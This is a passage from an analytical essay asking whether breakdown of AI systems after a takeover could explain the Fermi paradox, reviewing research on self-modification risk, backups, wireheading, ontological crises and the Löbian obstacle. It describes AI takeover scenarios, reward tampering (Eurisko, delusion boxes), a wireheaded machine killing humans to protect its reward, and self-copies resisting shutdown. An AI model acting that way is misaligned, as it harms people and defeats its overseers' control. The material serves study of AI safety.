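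Even where the reply works, it is a different hypothesis from machine failure. It assumes that the machines function perfectly and that we see nothing because of where and when observers can exist. A civilisation at our stage might have an excellent chance of spreading. The explanation also doesn't require a takeover, since machines that served their makers could expand just as fast. The commenter who proposed the reply acknowledged that even if every civilisation handled AI safely, we would still see nothing.

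In the grabby model, machine failure could still be one reason why so few quiet civilisations become grabby. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, if quiet civilisations last a million years on average, their chance of becoming grabby must be below about 1 in 10,000 for us to expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our Galaxy. The machine failure hypothesis requires many others, so the chance would have to be much lower.

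*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2023) presents an extreme version of the reply. If an AI could travel faster than light, the first one might seize the whole universe before another civilisation evolved, so any observers would have to be among the first to evolve. The scenario fails without faster-than-light travel, and the post acknowledges that such travel may be impossible and that the universe may be too large to fill.

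### Which catastrophes leave silence behind

Lewis's conclusion therefore holds for our Galaxy if civilisations are common in it. An AI catastrophe can explain the silence only if the machine stops working too, before it has sent out anything that spreads. A nuclear war started by AI weapons could explain it if the war also wrecked the machines and nobody recovered. A superintelligence that killed its makers could explain it if it then broke down before leaving its planet. If it kept working but never left, the silence would be due to whatever kept it there rather than to the takeover.

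Machine failure can explain the silence only if nearly every machine stops before it launches a probe that can copy itself. Suppose that a machine needs 100 years after its takeover to launch such a probe, and that it runs the same risk of a fatal breakdown every year. If such machines last 100 years on average, 37% of them launch a probe, and if they last 20 years, 0.7% do. The average would have to be under five and a half years for the expected number of launches to fall below one among the 100 million civilisations that Garrett's figures imply. The same machine would have to be competent enough to defeat an entire civilisation. A constant risk is a crude assumption, however. If the takeover itself caused the fault, for instance by removing the people who had kept the machine in repair, even machines that had been reliable until then could all stop soon afterwards.

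## Breakdown through faults, self-modification and internal conflict

A machine that has replaced its makers, or that runs everything for them, can still break down like any other computer. Turchin and Denkenberger list the ways this could happen to a singleton, meaning a single AI in charge of a whole civilisation. They start with the difficulty of testing, since every part added to a program multiplies the number of states it can be in. A system with only 300 on/off switches has 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can try them all, and some of the worst bugs may come from parts that work well separately but interact badly.

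### Faults in hardware and code

The lowest-level fault on the list is a hardware error in a critical place. If a decaying atom flips one bit in the description of the AI's goals, the AI may pursue the wrong goals from then on. This is probably also the easiest fault to prevent. The machine could store every bit three times and regularly correct any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, the chance that two flip together and the error survives is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. With five copies it is about one in 10¹⁷. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that error correction could keep a detailed description of an AI's goals intact for millions or billions of years. Bit flips are therefore mainly a danger to machines with a critical part that their designers never duplicated.

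Software bugs are harder to deal with, because a self-improving AI may add new ones whenever it rewrites itself. A thorough rewrite also means stopping the running version and starting another, and the AI may lose control of its surroundings while it reboots. Running both versions side by side would avoid this gap but create a second AI.

Some flaws have no effect for a long time. Many older computers count the seconds since 1970 in a 32-bit number that will overflow in January 2038, decades after programmers chose that format. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI's first programmers could likewise leave a mistake that becomes apparent only at a very late stage. In the comments on his post, Raiden imagined a complicated proof that an AI is safe, which convinces most researchers but contains a well-hidden flaw.

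### Conflict between the parts

Another failure on the list is a sub-program that copies itself, which could spread through the AI like a virus and make it malfunction. Turchin and Denkenberger write that a self-replicating rule killed Eurisko, an early self-improving program. That may be too strong, since elsewhere in the paper they say only that Eurisko had problems with a rule that hacked its internal measure of utility. They also suggest that an AI's subgoals could become separate agents that fight over its resources.

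An AI's caution about improving itself could produce rival copies. Before adopting an improved version of itself, a sensible AI would run it as a test and shut it down if the results were bad. The new version might resist being shut down, and it would have roughly the same abilities and resources as the original. A war between them could explain the silence only if it destroyed both, because a victory by either would leave a working machine.

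The last kind of conflict is with distant parts of the same AI, which may slip out of control because commands take so long to reach them. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, four hours to reach Neptune and more than four years to reach the nearest star. Delay becomes a serious problem only after the machine has spread to other stars, so it cannot explain why nobody spreads. Rebellious machines might also spread by themselves. Turchin told Raiden that replicators too simple for interstellar flight could still drift from comet to comet and fill the Galaxy in about a billion years.

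Turchin and Denkenberger add that an AI might fall victim to a virus-like message from a more intelligent alien AI. This can't stop every machine, because at least one would have to work well enough to send the message.

### The arithmetic of rewriting

How much damage self-modification does depends on how the risk changes from one rewrite to the next. If every rewrite has the same chance r of being fatal, the chance of surviving n of them is

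(1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.001, the machine has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000, so even a small risk per rewrite makes failure almost certain if the machine rewrites itself enough times.

Now suppose that the first rewrite is ten times as dangerous, with a 1% risk, but that each rewrite is a tenth less dangerous than the one before. The risks add up to

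0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 + … = 0.1

If the individual risks are small, the chance of survival is about e^(−R), where R is their sum. Here that chance levels off near e^(−0.1), or 90%, however many rewrites follow. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the risk starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% of its value with each rewrite.

| Risk that a rewrite is fatal | Survival after 100 rewrites | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
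|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every time | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% at first, then a tenth smaller each time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1% at first, then a hundredth larger each time | 84% | 0% | 0% |

The machine failure hypothesis works only if R is large before the first probe leaves. Garrett's figures implied about 100 million civilisations over the life of the Galaxy. For the expected number of surviving machines to drop to one, e^(−R) must be one in 100 million, which makes R about 18.4. At a constant risk of 0.1% per rewrite, this takes about 18,400 rewrites, or 50 years at one a day. In the third case it takes about 520 rewrites.

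A risk that falls slowly can still make a machine's eventual death certain, but that death may come too late to matter. If the nth rewrite has a risk of 1% divided by n, R grows without limit, yet the machine would need about 10⁴³ rewrites before its chance of survival fell to 37%, which would give it plenty of time to launch a probe.

### Does the risk rise or fall?

Raiden thinks that an AI that never becomes fully stable gets less stable with each modification, and that destructive technologies may come within its reach long before self-replicating probes do. He gave no evidence for this, but later theoretical work describes how such a decline in stability could happen.

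Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that can rewrite themselves at any time. Earlier work had shown that this ability is harmless to a perfectly rational agent, which would never choose a change that it expects to defeat its present goals. Tětek and colleagues found that it is not harmless to an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by some small amount ε. If the agent discounts the future by a factor γ per step, the value it stands to lose after t steps can be as large as

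ε / γ^(t−1)

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything it could have achieved. The loss grows because a discounting agent gives little weight to distant consequences, so a mistake that looks tiny today can be very large when its effects arrive. With γ = 0.99 and ε equal to one ten-thousandth of the maximum, the agent could lose everything after about 920 steps.

This is a worst case that assumes nobody corrects the agent from outside. Tětek and colleagues also found that the decline doesn't compound if the agent chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or goals. An agent that no longer pursues its original goals may still be able to build probes. Their result therefore supports Raiden only if the deterioration also damages the machine's abilities.

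A machine could test every proposed change to its own code before adopting it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no automatic test can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a program that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. A strict enough test can still reject every harmful change, but it will also reject some good ones. The theorem therefore limits how fast a cautious machine can improve, but does not show that the machine must eventually destroy itself.

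If the machine runs each test for a limited time on a limited number of candidates, it can guarantee that every rewrite it accepts improves the test score. But Moser and colleagues also have a more worrying result. They construct a chain of rewrites that the machine would accept because the score rises at every step, even though its true quality falls. This shows that such a decline is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would happen.

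There is also a good case that a competent machine would reduce the risk. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the machine's total risk of wrongly accepting a change and allow a smaller share of that risk for each successive decision. With a total limit of 5%, the machine may run a 2.5% risk on the first change, 0.83% on the second, 0.42% on the third and so on. These risks never add up to more than 5%, so under the method's assumptions the machine has at least a 95% chance of never accepting a change that fails to improve it. In one of their experiments, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical routine. When it adopted every change that passed a quick check, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one useless or harmful change within 40 rounds.

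The stricter standard requires more test cases, but the number grows slowly with each decision. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 240,000 cases are enough to give the machine a 90% chance of recognising an improvement of one percentage point at its first decision, and about 630,000 are enough at its thousandth. Recognising an improvement a tenth of that size takes a hundred times as many cases.

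The guarantee covers only what the tests measure, and it requires that the machine never rewrites the part that does the checking. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that if the machine rewrites its checker, the earlier guarantees need checking again. The survey treats whether they persist over long sequences of revisions as an open question.

The machine can also stop rewriting itself. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has reason to fear any more capable system, including one it creates by improving itself. It also may not need many rewrites. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, argue that an AI could reach a mild form of superintelligence even without recursive self-improvement, in which each version builds the next. Competition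 could force an AI to take risks with its own code, but a singleton has no competitors left. The hypothesis therefore requires both a constant or rising risk per rewrite and a machine that keeps rewriting itself after it no longer needs to.

Raiden replied to the possibility of early probes that any probe able to colonise the universe would have to be intelligent enough to fail in the same way as its parent. That seems doubtful for faults caused by self-modification, since a probe that copies its code exactly, with error correction, never rewrites itself.

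### Backups and the flaws they share

A machine at risk of occasional fatal faults would presumably keep copies of itself. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that if each of N independent copies fails with probability µ in a given period, all N fail in that period with probability µᴺ. With ten copies and a 10% chance of failure for each, the chance of losing them all is one in 10 billion. If the period is a year and the survivors replace lost copies promptly, the machine's expected lifetime is about 10 billion years, roughly the age of the Galaxy.

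Even ten copies will all fail eventually. Sandberg and Armstrong show that the machine can have a chance of surviving forever if the number of copies keeps growing, even very slowly. With a 10% risk of failure per copy, adding one copy each time the machine's age increases fivefold is enough.

All this depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a flaw common to all ten destroys them at once. The total risk is then

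0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

so the shared flaw has made total loss about 100 million times more likely, and further copies are useless against it. Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks of this kind to dominate in practice. A dormant design error is an obvious example, because every copy inherits it. A bad rewrite is another if the machine installs it everywhere before the fault appears.

Partial overlap does much less harm. If half the copies always fail together and the rest are independent, 18 copies give the same protection as ten independent ones. A single copy with a different design could therefore add more protection than a thousand identical ones. But copies with different designs are more likely to disagree. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that a less centralised AI would resist bugs better but be more prone to wars between its parts.

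Finnveden and colleagues suggest ways to get some benefits of variety without the wars. The machine could keep old, thoroughly tested versions of itself and restart them for important decisions. It could give several copies different experiences and follow the majority, or let AIs with less exposure to new situations supervise the ones that have to keep learning. They think it more likely than not that such a system could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to prevent. But they are arguing only about what is feasible, and they assume that someone has already worked out how to give an AI the intended goals.

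One of their more extreme precautions, halting technological progress altogether to avoid situations that might change the system's values, could itself keep a civilisation at home. A system that did this early might never leave its planet. The civilisation would then have stalled without the machine failing, as with the contented caretaker.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that any danger that can be mitigated is a poor explanation for the silence, because successful societies develop the cooperation needed to deal with it. That would leave only dangers that are unknown in advance yet very likely to strike, even for super-AIs, and the paper treats this combination as close to a contradiction. The combination is possible, though, since nearly every machine could contain a fault that none of them had found. But someone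 who proposes such a fault still has to explain why it would be so common.

### A population of one

Species with few members in a small habitat die out easily, because one shock can kill them all. In 2014 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggested that technological civilisations might put themselves in the same position by merging into a single planet-wide organism. Such a being could die of a self-replicating flaw, a bad bet on the next harvest or suicide. He was writing about group minds in general, but a civilisation that depends on one AI is a clear case.

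Schwitzgebel set out three conditions. Nearly all technological civilisations must merge in this way, the merged civilisation must die before it settles many other places, and its collapse must end advanced technology almost permanently. He thought the idea could be part of an answer to the Fermi paradox but not all of it.

A planet is more likely to fail if its independent societies merge. If it has 20 independent societies, each with a 50% chance of failing before it can send out probes, all 20 fail about once in a million cases. If they merge into one with the same chance of failing, the planet fails half the time. Half of all civilisations would still send out probes, so merging alone can't explain the Fermi paradox. A lone machine's faults can stop a whole planet, but being alone doesn't make those faults more likely, so there must be some other reason for them to be nearly certain.

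A reader objected that a single organism could coordinate easily, store resources and manage its risks better than rival states do. Schwitzgebel replied that nothing guarantees good judgement in the long run. Among many competing societies, the careful ones survive after the reckless ones die out. A civilisation of one gets no such selection, because a single fatal mistake ends it. Another reader thought colonies on several planets could quarantine an infected one. Schwitzgebel answered that any communication between them could carry an infection such as a computer virus. This is another example of a shared flaw, and it would be most dangerous if every colony ran the same software.

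### What a halt does to the makers

Schwitzgebel's second condition depends on how well people could live without the machine. He noted that few Californians could now survive as subsistence farmers. If an AI ran the power grid and halted, electricity could fail within minutes, because supply has to match demand continuously. Water pumps, refrigeration and communications would fail next, followed by food deliveries. City shops hold only enough food for a few days or weeks. People who had never farmed or repaired a generator would have to learn quickly, and the manuals might be stored on computers that no longer worked.

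Even if a disaster on this scale killed 99.9% of ten billion people, ten million would remain, comparable to the world's population when farming began. Humanity took roughly 12,000 years to get from farming to spaceflight, about a thousandth of the time a slow crossing of the Galaxy takes. The survivors might lack easily mined fuel, but they would have plenty of refined metal in the ruins and would know that advanced technology was possible.

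Dependence on machines for reproduction could prevent this recovery. The cells of an animal's body no longer reproduce independently, and a liver cell's genes survive only if the whole animal has offspring. Schwitzgebel imagined people becoming similarly dependent, with each individual sterile and new generations grown from centrally controlled genetic templates. If an AI running that system stopped and nobody could restart it, the species would die out within one lifetime, even if everyone had enough to eat, unless a fertile community remained somewhere.

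If the machine lost its defences against other AIs, a rival it had contained or an older copy that someone managed to start from storage could take over. If that AI worked, it could expand in the first machine's place, so the hypothesis would have to explain why the replacement failed too.

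## Halting through seized rewards, finished tasks and lost goals

A machine with sound hardware and code could still stop if it had no reason left to act. Turchin and Denkenberger list several ways this might happen. Such a failure could explain the silence only if it is likely in very capable machines and leaves them quiet. A machine that had lost its original goal but kept gathering matter and energy would be as visible as any other expanding civilisation.

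### Turing's halting problem

Turchin and Denkenberger start from the mathematician Alan Turing's halting problem, which they take to mean that nobody, including the AI itself, can predict whether or when an AI will halt. Turing proved only that no single program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. As with automatic tests for self-improvement, another program could run such a program on itself and then do the opposite of the result, which would prove the result wrong.

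We can still be certain whether many individual programs will halt. A program that counts down from ten and then exits will halt, while one that endlessly repeats "read the thermometer, adjust the heater" will keep running as long as each step takes a limited time and the hardware lasts. An engineer could build an AI around such a loop and limit the time for each round of planning, so that even a very hard problem would not stop it.

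Turing's sense of "halt" also differs from ceasing to act on the world. A program in an infinite loop never halts in his sense, although it may appear inactive from outside. The theorem therefore gives us no reason to expect that advanced machines will fall silent, and we need a separate mechanism to explain why they would.

### Wireheading

One candidate is wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* traces the word to experiments in the 1950s by James Olds and Peter Milner, who implanted electrodes in the reward areas of rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that delivered a small shock. The rats pressed it without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it and ignored food and water until they died.

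The formal definition in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates two numbers. If s is the state of the world and u\* measures how good that state really is, then

inner reward = u\*(s)

observed reward = d(u\*(s))

where d stands for whatever the agent's sensors do to the number on the way. The agent receives only the observed reward. In normal operation, d changes nothing. Suppose a chess robot earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and wins half its games. Both rewards then average 0.5. If the robot rigs its sensor to report 1 all the time and stops playing, the observed reward rises to 1 and the inner reward falls to 0. A wirehead maximises the observed reward at the expense of the inner one.

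*AIXIjs* (2017), a set of software demonstrations, includes a small grid world where an agent that steps on one special tile can replace all its later rewards with a number of about 10¹⁶. Doing so is rational for an agent that only maximises reward.

How confident does an agent have to be that such a shortcut exists before it tries it? Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own observations a delusion box. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that it has one, and r the average reward it expects from honest work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying the box is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if it would earn full marks wherever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

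P > Pr + (1 − P), or P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is 67% if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and 91% if it earns 0.9. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. But a capable machine could probably find a shortcut if there was one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that humans can easily see how such tricks would raise the reward, so there is no principled reason why an advanced learning system couldn't.

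#### What happened in Eurisko

The best-known historical case is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat of Stanford University began designing in 1976. It combined and altered concepts and rules of thumb, scored each one's worth and kept the best. It could also change the rules it used to judge its own work. Lenat left it running overnight and often found it doing nothing in the morning. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Lenat explains that the program had changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, which it could achieve by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

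*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports a second fault, from another run. Lenat noticed that the score of one new rule was rising steadily. The rule simply found the most highly rated concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

The first fault made Eurisko idle because inaction happened to satisfy the altered standard. The parasitic rule had to stay active because its score depended on undeserved credit for new concepts. A corrupted goal can therefore make a machine idle or keep it busy, depending on what earns the score.

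Neither fault put an end to Eurisko. Johnson treats the parasitic rule as an ordinary bug, and describes how the program designed the fleets that won a national war-game championship in 1981 and again the next year. According to Yampolskiy, Lenat's remedy was to put the scoring code where the program couldn't change it. Other faulty rules triggered themselves in an endless loop. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that the program recorded how much time and memory each function normally used, so it could detect when it was in danger of looping. Turing's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a check can be useful without being right about every possible program.

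Lenat was also there every morning to repair and restart the program. A machine that had killed its makers would have nobody to do this. Eurisko shows that a self-modifying program can switch itself off, and that a surviving engineer can easily repair it.

#### Would a powerful wirehead be quiet?

The rats suggest that a wireheaded machine would be passive, but the theory suggests otherwise. Ring and Orseau consider what happens if the outside world can alter or delete the agent's code. An agent that has fixed its reward at 1 can only lose if something changes its code. Its reward is then

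1 if its code is intact, and 0 if not

which is exactly the score of an agent whose only aim is to survive. Unlike a human drug user, it can still reason and take in information about the world. It might make itself safe by hiding, by removing threats or by negotiating. Yampolskiy adds that it might kill all humans in case they interfered with its reward. It would also need power, spare parts and protection from asteroids, so it would probably be active at least around its own planet.

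Whether the machine went further would depend partly on whether its reward had an upper limit. If the reward is stored in a counter with n bits, it can reach 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra bit roughly doubles the largest possible reward. Yampolskiy imagines a machine with no limit on its reward turning all the matter in the universe into memory to hold an ever larger number. We would expect to see signs of this. A machine with a maximum reward of 1 gains nothing from a larger counter.

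How far ahead the machine looks also matters. Ring and Orseau's agent adds up its rewards over a fixed number of future steps. If those steps cover a century, a probe that needs 1,000 years to reach another star adds nothing to the total. Ring and Orseau also argue that a survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent eventually stops taking that action, so it would never find out if the action had become harmless.

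A wirehead with a limited reward, a short horizon and few local threats might stay at home indefinitely. This would count as machine failure, because the wirehead would no longer do what its civilisation relied on it to do. But a wirehead that lacked any one of these features would have a reason to expand, and the hypothesis works only if nearly all wireheads stay at home.

#### Would a capable machine wirehead at all?

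Many researchers have thought that machines would avoid wireheading, which means seizing their rewards without doing the task. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's example of a chess machine that aims to win as many games as possible and keeps count of its wins in memory. The machine could raise the count directly. But if its goal is to win actual games of chess, it will predict that a version of itself that spends its time raising the count will win fewer games, and it will reject the change. Omohundro concludes that such a machine would work hard to avoid wireheading.

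Yampolskiy replies that no machine can predict the consequences of its changes perfectly. He argues that a superintelligence that judged changes to its reward function correctly 99% of the time would still go wrong as soon as someone turned it on, because it would make trillions of decisions a second. But very few of those decisions would be about changing its reward function, and it could refuse all such changes.

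His point about competition is more persuasive. Where many machines compete for resources, those that wirehead will fall behind. But a single AI in charge of a civilisation would have no rivals to displace it if it wireheaded.

Wireheading is also more likely to stop a weak machine than a strong one. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that a simple reward-seeking learner might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. Its developers would find it useless and try another design. The machine failure hypothesis requires an AI that starts wireheading only after its civilisation depends on it. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest this could happen because every round of self-improvement gives the AI another opportunity to tamper with its rewards. As before, repeated rewriting makes failure nearly certain only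 if the risk per rewrite doesn't fall fast enough.

### Finished tasks

hitthelimit argues that an AI stops because it has become capable enough to finish its work. This argument applies to a goal such as making a million paperclips, but not to making as many as possible or protecting a planet for as long as the universe lasts. Turchin suggested that an AI with an endless goal might arrange for the work to continue after it stopped. It could build self-repairing factories and then shut itself down. But those factories would still be working machines, and if the goal rewarded more output, the AI would have had reason to make them spread.

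Even a machine with a finite goal can remain unsure that it has finished. Suppose a machine counts the million paperclips it was meant to make, but estimates a 1% chance that it has miscounted. If each recount halves that chance, ten recounts reduce it to about one in 100,000, but no number of recounts reduces it to zero. If the machine values nothing else, it will always have a reason to check again, and might eventually use a great deal of energy on better instruments and stronger defences for the pile.

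A small penalty for effort would stop the machine from recounting forever. If success is worth 1 and the penalty for each recount is one millionth, the thirteenth recount is still worth making, since it removes a risk of about 1.2 in a million. The fourteenth removes only 0.6 in a million, so the machine stops. Cautious designers might well include such a penalty, and the machine would then go quiet after finishing its task.

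What a machine does after finishing its task can depend on a trivial detail of its design. Ring and Orseau describe a goal-seeking agent that scores 1 when it reaches its goal and 0 at every other time. Once it has succeeded, all its options are worth 0, and it breaks the tie by choosing the first option in a fixed order, which it then repeats for ever. The machine could dig for ever if "dig" came first, but a careful engineer would probably put "wait" first, which in this case would make silence more likely.

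The same agent might also fake its success by using a delusion box, a device that feeds it false observations. The value of reaching the goal halves with every step the agent takes, so success in ten steps is worth 1/1,024. If three false observations would convince the agent that it had succeeded, a working delusion box would be worth 1/8. The agent would therefore gain by trying the box if the chance that it exists is more than 1 in 128. The machine would soon be idle, but probably too soon to end a civilisation, because it would take the shortcut before it had done anything useful.

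A machine that stops after actually finishing its work is a similarly limited explanation for the silence, because any makers still alive could give it another task.

### Ontological crisis

An AI's goal could also lose its meaning when the AI learns more about the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls an agent's model of what exists its ontology. If the agent adopts a better ontology that lacks the things its goal refers to, it faces an ontological crisis and can't plan until the crisis is resolved. In his example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it replaces classical physics with a quantum theory in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is unclear what the agent should try to do.

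Consider a heating system with the goal of keeping as much caloric as possible in a tank. Caloric was an invisible fluid that many eighteenth-century scientists thought was responsible for heat. The system then learns that there is no such fluid and that heat comes from the motion of molecules. Three things could happen:

- The program looks for caloric in its new model, finds no entry and crashes.
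- It takes the goal literally. The tank contains no caloric whatever the system does, so every action scores zero and the default decides what it does next.
- It translates the goal into the new theory and continues heating the tank.

Translating the old goal keeps the system active but may change what it does. "Keep the temperature high" and "keep as much heat in the tank as possible" both seem faithful to the old goal, but melting ice serves only the second. Melting a kilogram of ice at 0°C takes as much heat as warming a kilogram of water by 80 degrees, yet the ice stays at 0°C as it melts.

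de Blanc offers a method of translation. His agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program looks for a pair of maps, one from each model to the other, that make the two models' predictions about movements and observations agree as closely as possible. The new value of a position is then the average of the old values, weighted by how strongly the map links it to each old position:

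new value of position j = sum over old positions i of (weight of i for j) × (old value of i)

In de Blanc's best result from ten runs, the right-hand end of the new corridor corresponds to the right-hand end of the old one, so his agent's goal survives intact. The middle position corresponds about equally to the second and third positions of the old corridor. This makes no difference to his agent, but it would matter to one whose goal was to stand in the third position from the left.

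| Position in the new corridor | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the third position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The second agent would move to the fourth position. Its makers might have preferred the third, but it would not stop. de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Still, he has good reason to expect that a translation will often exist, because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other wherever the old one worked.

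Raiden listed unresolved ontological crises among the faults that might make an AI fail as it learned more. But a machine that had become superintelligent would already have revised its picture of the world many times, and designs that stopped at every revision would have failed in the laboratory. The hypothesis therefore requires a late discovery, perhaps in fundamental physics, that breaks a method that worked for all the earlier ones.

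A goal defined in terms of the world risks an ontological crisis when the agent's theories change. Designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same. de Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory, because the inputs are only a proxy for what the makers care about, and the agent may manipulate them (wireheading). A machine can avoid both problems if it translates its goals successfully and judges changes to itself by what they do to the world, so the two problems are not enough to explain why machines everywhere would fail.

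### Losing the reasons to act

An AI might understand its goal perfectly but conclude that it has no reason to pursue it, and halt. Turchin and Denkenberger base this possibility on the philosopher David Hume's point that facts alone cannot prove how anyone ought to act, from which an AI could infer that its goals are arbitrary. They think this is especially likely in an AI that can revise its goals, such as one that works out what humans would want if they had more time and intelligence.

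But the conclusion doesn't follow, because if no fact can prove that the machine ought to continue, none can prove that it ought to stop. A machine also doesn't need a proof of its goals to pursue them. It predicts the results of its options, scores them and picks the best, and none of these steps requires the scoring to be justified.

Such a machine would also have a reason to keep its goals. Yampolskiy quotes an illustration by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows the pill would make him more likely to kill. Omohundro generalised the point by listing goal preservation among the basic drives of advanced AI. The orthogonality thesis implies that greater intelligence need not make a machine abandon its purpose.

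Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that goals may be less stable than this. If other agents can partly observe an AI's goals, the AI may benefit from changing them to bargain, make credible promises or resist blackmail. But switching itself off would usually be a poor way to gain these advantages.

A machine instructed to pursue only goals it could prove correct might halt. But Hume made his argument in 1739, and a machine wouldn't have to be superintelligent to discover it, so its makers would probably see the problem during testing.

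#### Infinite totals

The argument from infinity has more mathematical force. Turchin and Denkenberger take it from Bostrom. Suppose a machine aims to make the total amount of good in the universe as large as possible, and the universe contains infinitely many happy beings. Adding any finite amount x leaves the total unchanged:

∞ + x = ∞

Every action gives the same total, so the machine has no reason to prefer one to another. It doesn't even have to be sure that the universe is infinite. If it gives that possibility a probability p greater than zero, and the finite alternative has a value of x, its expected total is

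p × ∞ + (1 − p) × x = ∞

whatever x is. A one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite universe is enough to make all its options equal.

There are several ways to avoid this. The machine could compare the differences its actions make instead of the totals. Saving two lives would leave the same infinite total as saving one, but it would save one more life. The machine could also judge an action better if it does more good in a finite universe and no less in an infinite one. Or its designers could limit the values it adds up, as Ring and Orseau do by keeping each score between 0 and 1 and counting only a fixed number of future steps. These remedies raise difficult ethical questions, but a machine needs only a workable rule for choosing, and an engineer would soon notice if a program gave every option an infinite score.

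Turchin and Denkenberger mention other ideas that could disrupt a machine. If the universe must end, a goal such as making humans immortal is unattainable, and every action may again score zero. An AI that came to believe it was in a simulation within a simulation might try to please as many of the simulators as possible, or try to escape, and either would keep it very active.

### Proving a successor safe

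The last difficulty arises when a machine insists on proof that its successors are safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. In outline:

1. A machine acts only when it can prove that the action is safe.
2. It wants to build a successor that uses the same system of proof and follows the same rule.
3. It can't examine every future action in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe.
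4. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true", it can already prove X.
5. A system that gave this guarantee for every X could therefore prove everything, including that dangerous actions are safe, and its proofs would be worthless.

A consistent machine can give this kind of guarantee to a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation is weaker than the last. Turchin and Denkenberger list this obstacle as a possible cause of halting. The more natural result, though, is that the machine keeps its present program, which would protect it from the dangers of rewriting itself.

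The obstacle could still discourage expansion, because an intelligent probe is also a successor. A machine that required a general guarantee before launching anything could not send out copies of itself. But it would have the same trouble trusting its own future decisions, because it would make them using the same system of proof. The rule would therefore probably paralyse the machine from the start, when its makers could still change it.

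Later work on logical induction offers a way to relax the rule. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, and revises them as it calculates. It can learn to trust its own future probabilities without first proving that its reasoning is free of contradictions, so a machine can have well-founded confidence in its later reasoning even where Löb's theorem rules out proof. The method is theoretical and needs enormous computation, and it doesn't establish that any particular successor is safe.

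Even a machine that followed the strict rule could launch simple probes that copied a fixed program, if it could check everything that program might do. Turchin told Raiden that probes which never evolve would also be safe from philosophical crises, because they would have no theories to revise or goals to question.

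## What existing AI systems show about stability

The machine failure hypothesis is more plausible if AI becomes less stable as it becomes more capable. Nobody has built a machine that runs a civilisation or redesigns itself without human help, but researchers have spent several years measuring how often AI systems fail at long tasks and studying how they fail. Nearly all of this work concerns agents based on large language models, which are programs trained first to predict text and then to use tools and carry out tasks.

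### The half-life of an agent

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the most widely used figures. METR, a research non-profit, times human experts on software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to the agents' success rates. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate.

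The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for how success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. If T is the agent's 50% horizon, then

chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T)

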